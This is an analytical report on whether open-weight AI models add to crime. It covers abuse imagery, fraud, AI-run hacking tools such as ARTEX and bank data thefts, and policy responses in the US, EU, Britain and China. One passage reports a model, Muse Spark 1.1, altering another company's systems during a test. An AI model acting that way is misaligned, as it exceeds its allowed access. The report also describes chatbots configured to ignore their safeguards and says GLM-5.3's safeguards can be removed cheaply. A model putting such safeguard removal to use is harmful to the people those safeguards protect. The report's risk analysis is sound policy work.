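People who compare open weights with cars or encryption emphasise that they have many lawful uses and that potential victims of misuse can be better protected. Lawfare called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argued that governments should concentrate on securing computers. Open models can help with this. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. A critic in the same article replied that hospitals can't adapt as quickly as ransomware gangs, which can change their tactics in a week.

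Cars and encryption software are both inexact comparisons for open-weight models. A car has a number plate and can only be in one place, while a model can be copied without limit and nobody registers the copies. Encryption software is also easy to copy, but it mainly conceals and protects information. It can't break into a company by itself, which Kimi K3 did in AISI's simulation.

Comparing open-weight models with weapons emphasises how much harm one user could do. A general-purpose model is clearly not a weapon under Representative McCormack's 1934 test, which was based on what a machine was made for. But purpose is a poor guide if the same file can write a cover letter and attack a network.

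Before its weights are released, a leading model resembles a machine gun in that it is expensive to make and has few suppliers, so a government can find them. Once released, it resembles PGP or a printable gun design, which nobody could erase. A government would therefore find it much easier to enforce a restriction on publishing than one on possession, but only against developers it can reach.

Which comparison is most useful depends on the crime.

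| | Fraud | Cyberattack | Biological harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful use of the same ability | Everyday writing and translation | Finding and repairing flaws | Specialised research |
| Chokepoints outside the model | Banks, phone operators, advertising platforms | Software makers, for some flaws | Companies that make DNA to order |
| Who bears the loss | Customers and banks | Firms, hospitals and the people they serve | Potentially anyone |
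| Cost of hardening | Moderate, and much of it already exists | High for old systems | Very high and slow |
| Closest comparison | Cars or telephones | Encryption, with more power to attack | Weapons |

A model that can write a polite invoice reminder can also write a fraudulent one, so no filter could remove the second ability and leave the first. Older open models can already do both, so restricting new ones would prevent little fraud. New models could still increase fraud by making it cheaper. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) warned that GLM-5.2 would make attacks easier to automate and personalise. But scammers still have to send the victim a message and collect a payment, and companies can slow or block both.

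Cyberattack is the hardest case because a permanent limit would deprive many defenders of a cheap tool they can run privately, while immediate publication gives attackers the same tool before slower organisations have protected themselves. Delaying publication is therefore more attractive than it is for fraud, since a few months can help a great deal if defenders use them to repair widely used software. Delay becomes less valuable once the most important repairs are in place or another developer has published an equally capable model.

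Among the possible harms from open models, biological harm best supports comparing them to weapons. AISI reports that AI models now outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended chemistry and biology questions, writing laboratory procedures and troubleshooting experiments. It also estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months, so open models will probably have similar knowledge soon if they don't already. These results don't show that a novice could make a weapon, which would also take materials, equipment and practical skill. But one successful attack could kill many people, and society can't heal people as quickly as it can fix a browser.

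Even in biology, the case for restricting dangerous knowledge is much stronger than the case for restricting the whole model. Most users would never notice if a model knew nothing about making pathogens more dangerous, and filtering has worked better in biology than in other areas. Legitimate researchers could use a fuller model under supervision. Özcan and colleagues also want stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Companies that make the DNA can still refuse suspicious orders after a model's weights are public, whether the customer learned what to order from an open model, a closed one or a library.

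## What crime has been traced to open-weight models?

Offenders have used open-weight image models to make sexual abuse imagery of children and fake nude pictures of adults. These are the best-documented crimes involving open weights, and there is much less evidence of fraud and hacking. Investigators have found that attackers used open models in a few computer attacks since 2025, but in other cases they could not tell which model was used. Developers of closed models publicly report much of the misuse they detect, which may make closed models look more popular with criminals than they are.

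### How to assess marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open models, meaning what they add to the existing means of crime:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
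4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

How much crime open models add depends on what they are compared with. Suppose criminals would run 1,000 scams a year with older tools, 1,300 if they also had closed models, 1,340 if they had open models instead, and 1,350 if they had both. Open models then add 340 scams if criminals have no closed models, but only 50 if they do. The smaller figure is the relevant one for a law that restricts only open models, because criminals could still try to use closed ones.

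Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. An incomplete study means that nobody has measured the risk properly, not that the risk is low. In two preliminary assessments of their own, they rated the marginal risk of open models as low for finding software flaws automatically and considerable for fake sexual images.

The first rating is now out of date. In 2024 the paper reported no known cases of criminals successfully using open models to find flaws, and it assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. The framework has held up better, although it doesn't weigh the benefits of releasing a model against the risks or cover unforeseen dangers.

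### Sexual images

People made fake sexual images long before open models existed. Some used Photoshop, and by 2020 an automated service on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open image models made it much easier to produce new images of a chosen person. Once someone has trained a model further on photographs of that person and shared the altered version, people with no technical skill can use it. Many of these models are small enough to run on a phone or laptop.

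In 2025, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted almost 35,000 publicly downloadable image models that had been altered to imitate particular people. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since late 2022, and 96 percent of the models depicted women. Making such a model took as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a consumer computer. The download count does not show how many images people made, and some of the images were presumably not sexual. The connection with open weights is unusually direct because the researchers counted the altered models themselves.

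Most of these models were on Civitai, a website for sharing image models. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that users had put more than 5,000 of the removed models on Hugging Face. The payment companies had succeeded in changing one website's policy, but copies of the files had already spread.

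The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse imagery, has recorded rapid growth in material made with AI. In 2023 it found more than 20,000 AI-generated images posted on one dark web forum in a month. Its analysts assessed about 11,000 of them and judged that nearly 3,000 broke British law. The IWF warned that offenders could legally download everything they needed and make images offline, where nobody could detect them.

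AI-generated abuse videos came later. The IWF found 13 in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025, and it placed 65 percent of the 2025 videos in the most severe legal category. Some appeared to come from a freely available model that offenders had trained further on abuse material. The IWF's totals do not show which model made each video, and they depend on where its analysts look, but better searching alone is very unlikely to explain such a large increase.

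NCMEC, the American clearinghouse for reports of child sexual abuse images, received more than a million reports linked to AI in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024. Bloomberg reported that most came from Amazon, which had found abuse images in data it had collected for training AI, so the total is not evidence that offenders generated a million new images.

Closed models can cause the same harm if their developers allow it. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X asked its built-in model, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. X then restricted the feature, but developers cannot restrict image models that people have already downloaded.

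Open models therefore add a lot of risk in this area compared with either Photoshop or closed models that have working safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was generally infeasible to stop ordinary image models from spreading, but that authorities could and should act against versions tailored to this abuse. Britain has since legislated against models made to produce child abuse images.

### Fraud

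Fraud is much harder to connect with a particular model. A fake image may come from an altered model that researchers can find and download, but a scam message rarely contains evidence of what software wrote it. British figures on transfer scams record the type of scam, where it began and how much it cost, none of which helps to separate open models from closed ones.

Some sellers advertise chatbots to criminals as having no safeguards. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two such chatbots, both called WormGPT. One was apparently Grok with instructions to ignore its safeguards, and the other was apparently based on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French developer Mistral. Sellers could evidently make much the same product with either a closed or an open model, which suggests that open models add fairly little risk for ordinary scam messages. However, only the seller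 using Grok risked losing access to the model.

OpenAI has reported that scam networks used ChatGPT to write and translate messages. It also estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as criminals used it to commit them. OpenAI has an interest in making this comparison look favorable, and counting conversations does not measure how much money people lost or saved. Nobody can produce a similar estimate for open models running on private computers.

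### Computer attacks

The clearest cases of hacking with open models involve ARTEX, an open-source program released in July 2026 that can carry out most of an intrusion by itself. It sends each task to whichever language model its user chooses and acts on the answer. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that its developer intended it for authorised security tests and withdrew it on 8 October after its criminal use became known. By then, people had made copies. An FBI alert reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) describes altered versions, archived copies and a commercial edition. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, though some may belong to legitimate testers.

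In September and October 2026, an attacker used ARTEX to steal personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) traced the campaign to servers the attacker had used. The attacker relied mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash but also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 through Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026).

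DeepSeek v4.1-flash and GLM-5.3 are open-weight models, while Grok 4.6 is apparently closed. The summary of AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026) mentions Claude Code but not DeepSeek, so a reader could easily conclude that the attacker relied on a closed model. But Claude Code can work with other companies' models, so its use does not prove that the attacker used a Claude model.

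The public accounts do not establish where DeepSeek ran. Vehent (2026) argues in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* that closing accounts cannot stop such attacks. But DeepSeek also sells access to its models, so if the attacker was a customer, the company would have had an account to close.

In at least some of the intrusions, the attacker found services that returned a person's records to anyone who supplied a valid identifier, then tried one identifier after another. Vehent, a security engineer, notes that testers have reported this flaw for twenty years. A person could have exploited it with a simple script, so the models mainly added speed and scale. The attacker also had access to Grok, so a successful ban on open models might only have shifted more of the work to a closed one. That would still have helped a little, because a closed model's developer would have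 had a chance to notice the misuse.

Other cases involve spies. In October, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reported that a group it calls VAPOR PANDA had used ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. In 2025 Google found that Russian malware deployed against Ukraine used an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder, to write its commands. The malware reached the model through Hugging Face's servers, so this use of the model was not private. Google has also seen a group linked to China run open-weight models on cloud computers it had broken into, where the developer had no way to monitor or stop the models.

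### A ransomware attack with an unknown model

Investigators often see only the victim's side of an attack. In November 2026 the security company Bitdefender described how a criminal working with the 3AM ransomware group broke into a group of British schools. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* concluded that a person ran part of the attack and a language model probably ran the rest.

The evidence for this is mostly timing. On 13 September the attacker ran a command, repeated it 41 seconds later, changed one part of it 49 seconds after that, and rewrote it completely for a different tool after another 47 seconds. A person would normally need longer for a complete rewrite than for a small correction, but across nine retries the delay was always between 40 and 101 seconds, however much the command changed. Moving on to a new task took minutes. This suggests that a person chose the tasks and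 a model corrected the errors. The attacker also tried to log in to the schools' backup software in a way that did not match its manual, a typical mistake for a model working from memory.

Bitdefender could not examine the attacker's computer, so it could not tell which model the attacker had used, whether the model ran locally or remotely, or whether a person was copying commands from a chatbot by hand. The case is good evidence that AI helped a ransomware criminal, but it should not count as evidence for or against open weights.

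Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes a more elaborate operation from May. An attacker used a commercial coding assistant to coordinate about a dozen AI agents, which wrote malware and tested it against three security products. The agents produced nearly 80 modules, and the attacker later used the results to deploy ransomware. Because the assistant was commercial, it probably ran on a closed model, but some commercial assistants also let customers choose an open one.

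| Case | Model | Open or closed | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian malware in Ukraine, 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder | Open | Hugging Face's servers |
| Malware development, May 2026 | Not named | Unknown | Commercial coding assistant |
| South Korean finance, autumn 2026 | Mainly DeepSeek v4.1-flash | Mostly open | Not established |
| VAPOR PANDA, reported October 2026 | DeepSeek and another model | At least partly open | Not established |
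| 3AM attack on schools, September 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers had used AI against organisations around the world, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) lists signs of an automated attack, such as very quick changes to failed requests or the word "artex" in network traffic. These signs can identify the program directing the attack, but they reveal little about which model it uses. The American cyber security agency CISA has also responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026).

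### Did AI play a part in 84 percent of ransomware attacks?

*Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey by Semperis (2026), a company that sells protection against ransomware. Semperis surveyed 1,200 IT and security professionals whose organisations had all suffered at least one successful ransomware attack, and 84 percent of them reported that criminals had exploited AI. CBS News publicised the survey in October 2026 under the headline *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*, which is misleading because the survey counted victims rather than attacks.

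The share of organisations that saw signs of AI could be much higher than the share of attacks that showed them, since 69 percent of the organisations had suffered several successful attacks within a year. If 100 organisations each suffered two attacks, and 84 of them saw signs of AI in one of the two, then 84 percent of organisations would have seen signs of AI, but in only 42 percent of the attacks.

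"Exploited AI" is also a broad description that could cover both a criminal who asked a chatbot to correct the spelling in an email and one who let a model run the whole intrusion. Most victims can't observe the attacker's tools and have to guess what they were from the attack itself. Even Bitdefender's specialists could only partly work this out after a detailed investigation. Companies that sell security products also benefit when customers worry about new kinds of attack.

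Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026), from another security company, found that 65 percent of ransomware victims thought AI had made the attack more effective. The two surveys suggest that many security staff believe ransomware criminals use AI, and that belief is probably correct. But the headline figures do not separate open models from closed ones, so they provide no evidence about the marginal risk of open weights.

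### Why closed models dominate the public record

Several developers of closed models publish reports of the misuse they find in their own records. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demanded ransoms, some of more than $500,000. By October 2025, OpenAI had reported disrupting more than forty malicious networks. Anthropic later examined accounts that its automated safeguards and investigators had flagged up to March 2026, and counted 13,873 hostile actions covering 482 techniques from a standard catalogue of hacking methods.

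Nobody can collect a comparable record for open models running on private machines. This creates a detection bias, because the public record depends on where people can look as well as where crime happens. Suppose 1,000 criminals use closed models and 1,000 use open ones. If closed developers catch 30 percent of the first group, and investigators identify the model for 2 percent of the second, the public record will contain 300 cases with closed models and 20 with open ones. Closed models would account for 94 percent of the known cases but half of the criminals.

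Nobody knows how much criminal use of each kind of model goes undetected, so the published cases can't show which kind criminals prefer. Uneven detection also doesn't justify assuming that open models are used in a large amount of hidden crime. Many criminals may use closed models because those models are more capable and need no special hardware, and some may not use AI at all.

Closed developers' reports also include only misuse that the developer detected and chose to publish, and a developer may want to appear vigilant or make open competitors look dangerous. Anthropic's count is of hostile actions rather than successful crimes. It includes many actions by the same people, and some of the actions presumably failed.

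The best evidence about private use comes from the attackers' own computers. CrowdStrike could name the models in the South Korean case because the attacker had left settings and records of past sessions on a server. Police can look for the same things when they seize a suspect's computer. This evidence is also biased toward careless criminals, who are more likely to leave it behind.

The problem affects image abuse less. The altered models are often public, websites count the downloads, and the IWF can find the finished images without access to the offender's computer. This may partly explain why the evidence against open models is so much stronger for images than for fraud and hacking.

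### How defenders have used AI

Open models also help people under attack, as GLM-5.2 did at Hugging Face. Running the model privately keeps passwords and customer records inside the company and lets staff examine malicious code without the model refusing because the work looks like hacking. One case can't show how often open models prevent losses, and successful defences may go unreported for the same reason that private misuse does.

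Open models probably contributed little to the best-known recent defensive success. PHP is a programming language that runs an estimated 70 percent of websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency patches for two critical flaws that researchers had found with the help of OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws had leaked early. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their websites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

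By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no mass exploitation. The quick repairs probably helped, though CrowdStrike had judged on 23 October that the flaws were hard to exploit, which would also explain why few attackers succeeded. The case is good evidence that AI can find serious flaws in time for defenders to repair them, and weaker evidence for publishing weights, because the researchers appear to have used closed models.

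### Capability tests and predictions

Government tests measure what a model can do in a controlled setting, but they do not show whether anyone has used it for crime. Kimi K3, for example, completed one full attack on AISI's simulated network. The South Korean attacker did not need that level of skill, because some of the banks' systems had much simpler weaknesses. A weaker open model can therefore already be useful to criminals.

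Tests are still valuable because crime records arrive late. By the time investigators trace a crime to a model, people may have been downloading its weights for months. For biological weapons, tests and expert judgement are almost the only evidence available, because no biological attack has been publicly traced to an open-weight model. This is reassuring about the past, but it is weak evidence about newer models, which contain much more knowledge.

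*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. Stephen Casper and his co-authors outline two hypothetical scenarios and make nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur.

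Making the predictions falsifiable prevents people from claiming afterwards that they had expected whatever happened. But predictions about how the first attack will occur can't be properly tested until one happens, and a single attack could match several of them by chance.

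## What have governments done about open-weight models?

By December 2026, none of the United States, the European Union, Britain or China had imposed a general ban on open-weight models. American officials considered restricting Chinese models in July, but the main rule they adopted that autumn covered chips. The EU requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce their risks, even if they publish the weights. Britain has legislated against models made to produce child abuse images.

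### American policy before Kimi K3

In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on communications policy, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. It advised the government to collect evidence on their marginal risk and prepare to act if that risk grew.

The Biden administration's export rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. As *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out, the rule excluded models whose weights were public. A developer could therefore avoid the licence by publishing the weights, which would also make them available to the countries the rule was meant to keep them from. The rule also excluded closed models weaker than the best open one, so a better open release would have exempted some closed models too. Officials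 had judged that the benefits of open models still outweighed their risks. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

A closed model is much easier to restrict. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for customers worldwide. The order affected every lawful user, but it worked at once because they all depended on one company.

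### The dispute over Kimi K3

In mid-July 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which performed nearly as well as the best American models. Within days, Axios reported that parts of the Trump administration were reviving earlier attempts at a de facto ban on foreign open models. Zhang (2026) relayed that report in a Chinese state newspaper article, *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, along with Chinese experts' prediction that a ban would not slow China's progress.

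Officials had several options, including making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare. Another option was the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms may not supply with controlled goods without a licence. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported in June that a government panel had already approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the list, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

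A White House official accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and of distilling American models, which means training a model on another model's answers. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. The accusations had little to do with crime committed using Moonshot's models. If they were true, the government could punish the people responsible without restricting anyone who used the finished model.

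Technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 77 signatories at first, according to PPC Land, and eventually more than 230. The signatories accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that a developer cannot control them after release. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as attackers' models, and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They asked the government to address unlawful copying with narrower laws and to help start-ups and researchers get computing power. Many signatories sell chips or cloud services, or build products on cheap open models, so they had a commercial interest in the outcome.

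OpenAI signed too, although Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported on 22 July that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open models. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 27 July that the company had "never advocated" a ban, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). He called less capable open models "a public good" and said stopping American companies from using Chinese models would do little to stop hostile governments or criminals.

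Anthropic instead wants the government to keep powerful chips from authoritarian states, stop large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Amodei worries most about biology, where an attacker might move quickly while defenders need years. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would benefit if cheaper open rivals faced more obstacles. This conflict of interest does not make its argument wrong, but it is a reason to examine its evidence carefully.

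### What Washington did next

Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reports that by August the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers criticised its approach as "ad-hoc". The measures included a voluntary review of new models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that the review apparently excludes open models, partly because of the industry's campaign. He says Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's systems during a test, and objects that the next version would not be reviewed simply because Meta planned to publish its weights.

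*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the administration had neither banned Chinese open models nor put their developers on the Entity List over distillation. A listing would have had limited effect on existing models. Z.ai (Zhipu) was already on the list when it published GLM-5.3. The listing limited what American companies could sell to Z.ai, but Americans could still download its model.

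Anthropic, which bears the loss when others distil its models, meanwhile made them harder to distil. Zhou reports that the company restricted changes to conversation histories, banned tens of thousands of accounts, and said it had cut the reasoning that others could extract by 90 to 99 percent. These measures might slow the next open model, but they cannot affect models that people have already downloaded.

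Congress concentrated on the government's own purchases. Zhou describes two proposals, neither of which had become law by mid-October:

- **The China FIREWALL Act**, introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from buying or using AI models from "foreign entities of concern", or software built on them. It has exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.
- **Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill** would bar the Defense Department from using models by ten named developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. It also covers models substantially derived from theirs, so that a supplier could not get around the ban by retraining and renaming a Chinese model.

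The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes another bill, which would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint investigation. They compared Chinese models with Huawei and ZTE telecommunications equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove the equipment. The committees' 12 recommendations included records of which models a product contains, an American open-weight programme, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

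The Huawei comparison is useful for judging the danger of relying on a foreign supplier, but much less useful for judging the risk of crime. Removing a Chinese model from a federal office would protect the office from hidden faults in that model, but would not stop a criminal from using the same model to attack the office. The procurement bills would not have taken any tools away from the attacker in the South Korean bank thefts.

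### China's position

Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, which gives it more influence over the best open models than any American agency has. So far it has let the releases continue. On 17 July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness" but also to "ensure security and controllability". *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that the government wants both and hasn't decided how to balance them.

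Open releases bring Chinese companies attention, investment and foreign users, and put pressure on American rivals' prices. Webster doubts that China would end these releases out of fear of dissidents, because people there already have to identify themselves to reach a large audience online. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger. According to the House investigation, Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. China might therefore restrict open weights for its own reasons, as France did with the telegraph.

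### The European and British rules

The EU's AI Act partially exempts developers of free and open-source models. They do not have to prepare the technical documents that other developers must keep for regulators and for companies that build on their models. They still need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of their training data. These duties began in August 2025 for new models, and the European Commission's power to fine developers began a year later.

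The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of that number is:

calculations ≈ 6 × parameters used for each token × tokens of training text

Training a model that uses 40 billion parameters for each token on 50 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations, which is over the limit. Training it on half as many tokens would take 6 × 10²⁴, which is below the limit. The limit is easy to check before release, but it measures the computation used in training rather than danger. As developers learn to train models more efficiently, increasingly capable models will fall below the limit, although the Commission can designate a model that does.

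Developers above the limit must test their models, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties are mostly hardening, but the act also lets the Commission enforce them through restriction, by ordering a developer to withdraw or recall a model. For an open-weight model, a recall could only stop further official downloads.

Some "open" models may not qualify for the exemption. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences that require a separate agreement from users above a certain size. The House investigation reports that new Chinese licences require this of some large commercial users.

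Britain's restriction is much narrower. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law in April, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI tool designed to produce child sexual abuse images, with up to five years in prison. It also lets ministers authorise developers and child-protection groups to test whether ordinary models can produce such images. Previously, testers risked prosecution because producing a test image was a crime. The act's provisions take effect on different dates, so police did not gain every new power when it passed.

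The offence lets police act against someone who has such a model, even if he has not yet made any images with it or has deleted those he made. But if he altered the model in private, police may not find out about it until they have seized his computer.

| Measure | Type of response | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Laws against fraud, hacking and abuse images | Policing | In force, whatever tool the offender used |
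| American voluntary model review | Hardening | Operating, apparently without open models |
| American liability for hosting Chinese models | Liability | Considered in July |
| American bans on Chinese models in government | Restriction on one group of users | Proposed |
| American limits on chips and remote computing | Restriction on an ingredient | In force, tightened in November |
| EU duties for models with systemic risk | Hardening, with power to restrict | In force |
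| British offence covering models made for child abuse images | Restriction on a separable component | Law since April |
| Chinese control over domestic developers | Possible restriction | Open releases continue |

None of these measures relies on insurance, which is hard to arrange for weights that anyone can run.

### Could a ban work through hosting and cloud firms?

A general ban on new open models would burden many lawful users and prevent little fraud, since older models can already write scam messages. MacCarthy calls a general ban "a terrible idea" but wants the government to ban particular models that fail a safety assessment.

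He argues that such a ban is enforceable. Most people would get the weights from a website such as Hugging Face, or run the model on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and these companies are all subject to American law. Ordinary businesses would avoid an outlawed model. He compares the ban to gun bans, which many countries enforce even though some criminals ignore them.

Congress used a similar method against TikTok in 2024, when it passed a law that threatened app stores and hosting companies, rather than the app's users, with fines. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but President Trump then repeatedly delayed enforcing it.

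The journalist Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, replies that people share published weights around the world within minutes. A ban would stop legitimate American companies and researchers from using the model, while criminals abroad would download it anyway. ChinaTechNews' *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) adds that a ban would put American researchers at a disadvantage and could damage safety talks with Beijing.

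Each side is right about a different group of users. MacCarthy's ban would probably keep mainstream companies from using a model, as sanctions kept them from using Tornado Cash for a time. It would also stop some casual offenders, especially from using the largest models. Webster notes that the most capable can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. But MacCarthy compares outlawed models with stolen credit cards and other goods sold on the dark web, and criminals still buy those goods. His comparison with guns is also weak, because police can seize a gun but can't seize every copy of a file.

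A determined group could get open-weight models without Hugging Face. In 2023 Meta shared its first LLaMA model only with approved researchers, but within about a week someone had put the weights on a file-sharing network. Chinese hosting sites and foreign data centres would also remain available. MacCarthy accepts that jurisdiction is the real problem and proposes cooperation with China, which already works with the United States against child abuse networks and scam centres. Until the two countries agree on which models are dangerous, an American ban would reduce lawful use much more reliably than it would reduce serious crime.

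Narrower duties would burden lawful users less. A hosting site could remove versions altered for child abuse, and a cloud company could investigate a customer whose rented computers were attacking banks. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that companies providing access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse. They can see accounts and payments that the original developer can't. These measures don't help when a model runs on a criminal's own computer.

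### Tests and delays before release

A test before release is the only proposal that could catch a dangerous ability before anyone has a copy. The law firm Mishcon de Reya favours rules based on capability, risk and enforceable controls, rather than on openness alone. Deciding which version to test is difficult. According to the House investigation, someone can remove GLM-5.3's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing power. Testing the model with its safeguards on would therefore reveal little about how criminals could use it.

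MacCarthy replies that people can defeat the safeguards of closed models too, and that developers should still install them. This is a good argument for safeguards, but open and closed models still aren't equally safe, because only a closed model's developer can act against misuse after release. If testers measure the harm each model could do in realistic conditions, a closed model might pass while an open model with identical abilities fails. A test that applies equally to both could therefore become a ban on the most capable open models. Supporters of such a test would have to defend that result openly and decide how much added risk is acceptable.

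Testing also depends on the developer's cooperation. American officials could make testing a condition of selling in the United States, which MacCarthy thinks would give Washington leverage over China. This condition would matter to Moonshot if it wanted American customers, but less to a developer that only wanted to publish its model's weights.

Staged release has the same weakness. Suppose a government makes a developer wait three months so that defenders can use its model first. If a foreign rival publishes an equally capable model after one month, criminals are delayed by only one month, while the first developer's lawful users must wait two more. Officials could end the delay as soon as a comparable model appeared, but developers might then race to avoid being second. Z.ai chose to delay GLM-5.3 by two weeks, so short delays are possible, but one company's choice is little evidence about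 whether rivals would accept longer ones.

### Export controls

American export rules generally do not cover software that is freely available to the public. The government could make an exception and control weights, as it did with some files for 3D-printed guns. But an American developer that had to check the nationality of everyone who downloaded its model could no longer publish it openly. Just Security makes this objection and adds that export controls do little about misuse within the United States. Requiring a licence for American weights also could not stop a Chinese developer from publishing its own.

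Chips offer governments a better chokepoint than model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced limits meant to stop companies from avoiding the chip rules by renting computers in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. It also requires licences to send such chips to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

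These controls could slow the training of future Chinese models, both open and closed, because chip restrictions cannot target only the models intended for public release. If Moonshot did use banned chips for K3, this would show that the earlier controls did not block all access to those chips, but not that they had no effect. According to another article in Just Security, export controls may gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI.

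### Making developers liable

Liability could give a developer a reason to test a model and remove dangerous knowledge before publishing it. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill to strengthen liability, SB 1047, which would have let the state sue developers who failed to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. If someone altered a large model for less than $10 million, the original developer would still have been responsible for the altered version. Supporters could argue that the developer had created the danger. Opponents feared that no company would publish weights if it had to answer for changes by strangers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

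The EU's new product liability rules treat software as a product and apply to products sold or supplied from 9 December 2026. They exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A person injured through a commercial model could claim compensation, but would have to show that the model was defective, which may be difficult if it did what a criminal asked.

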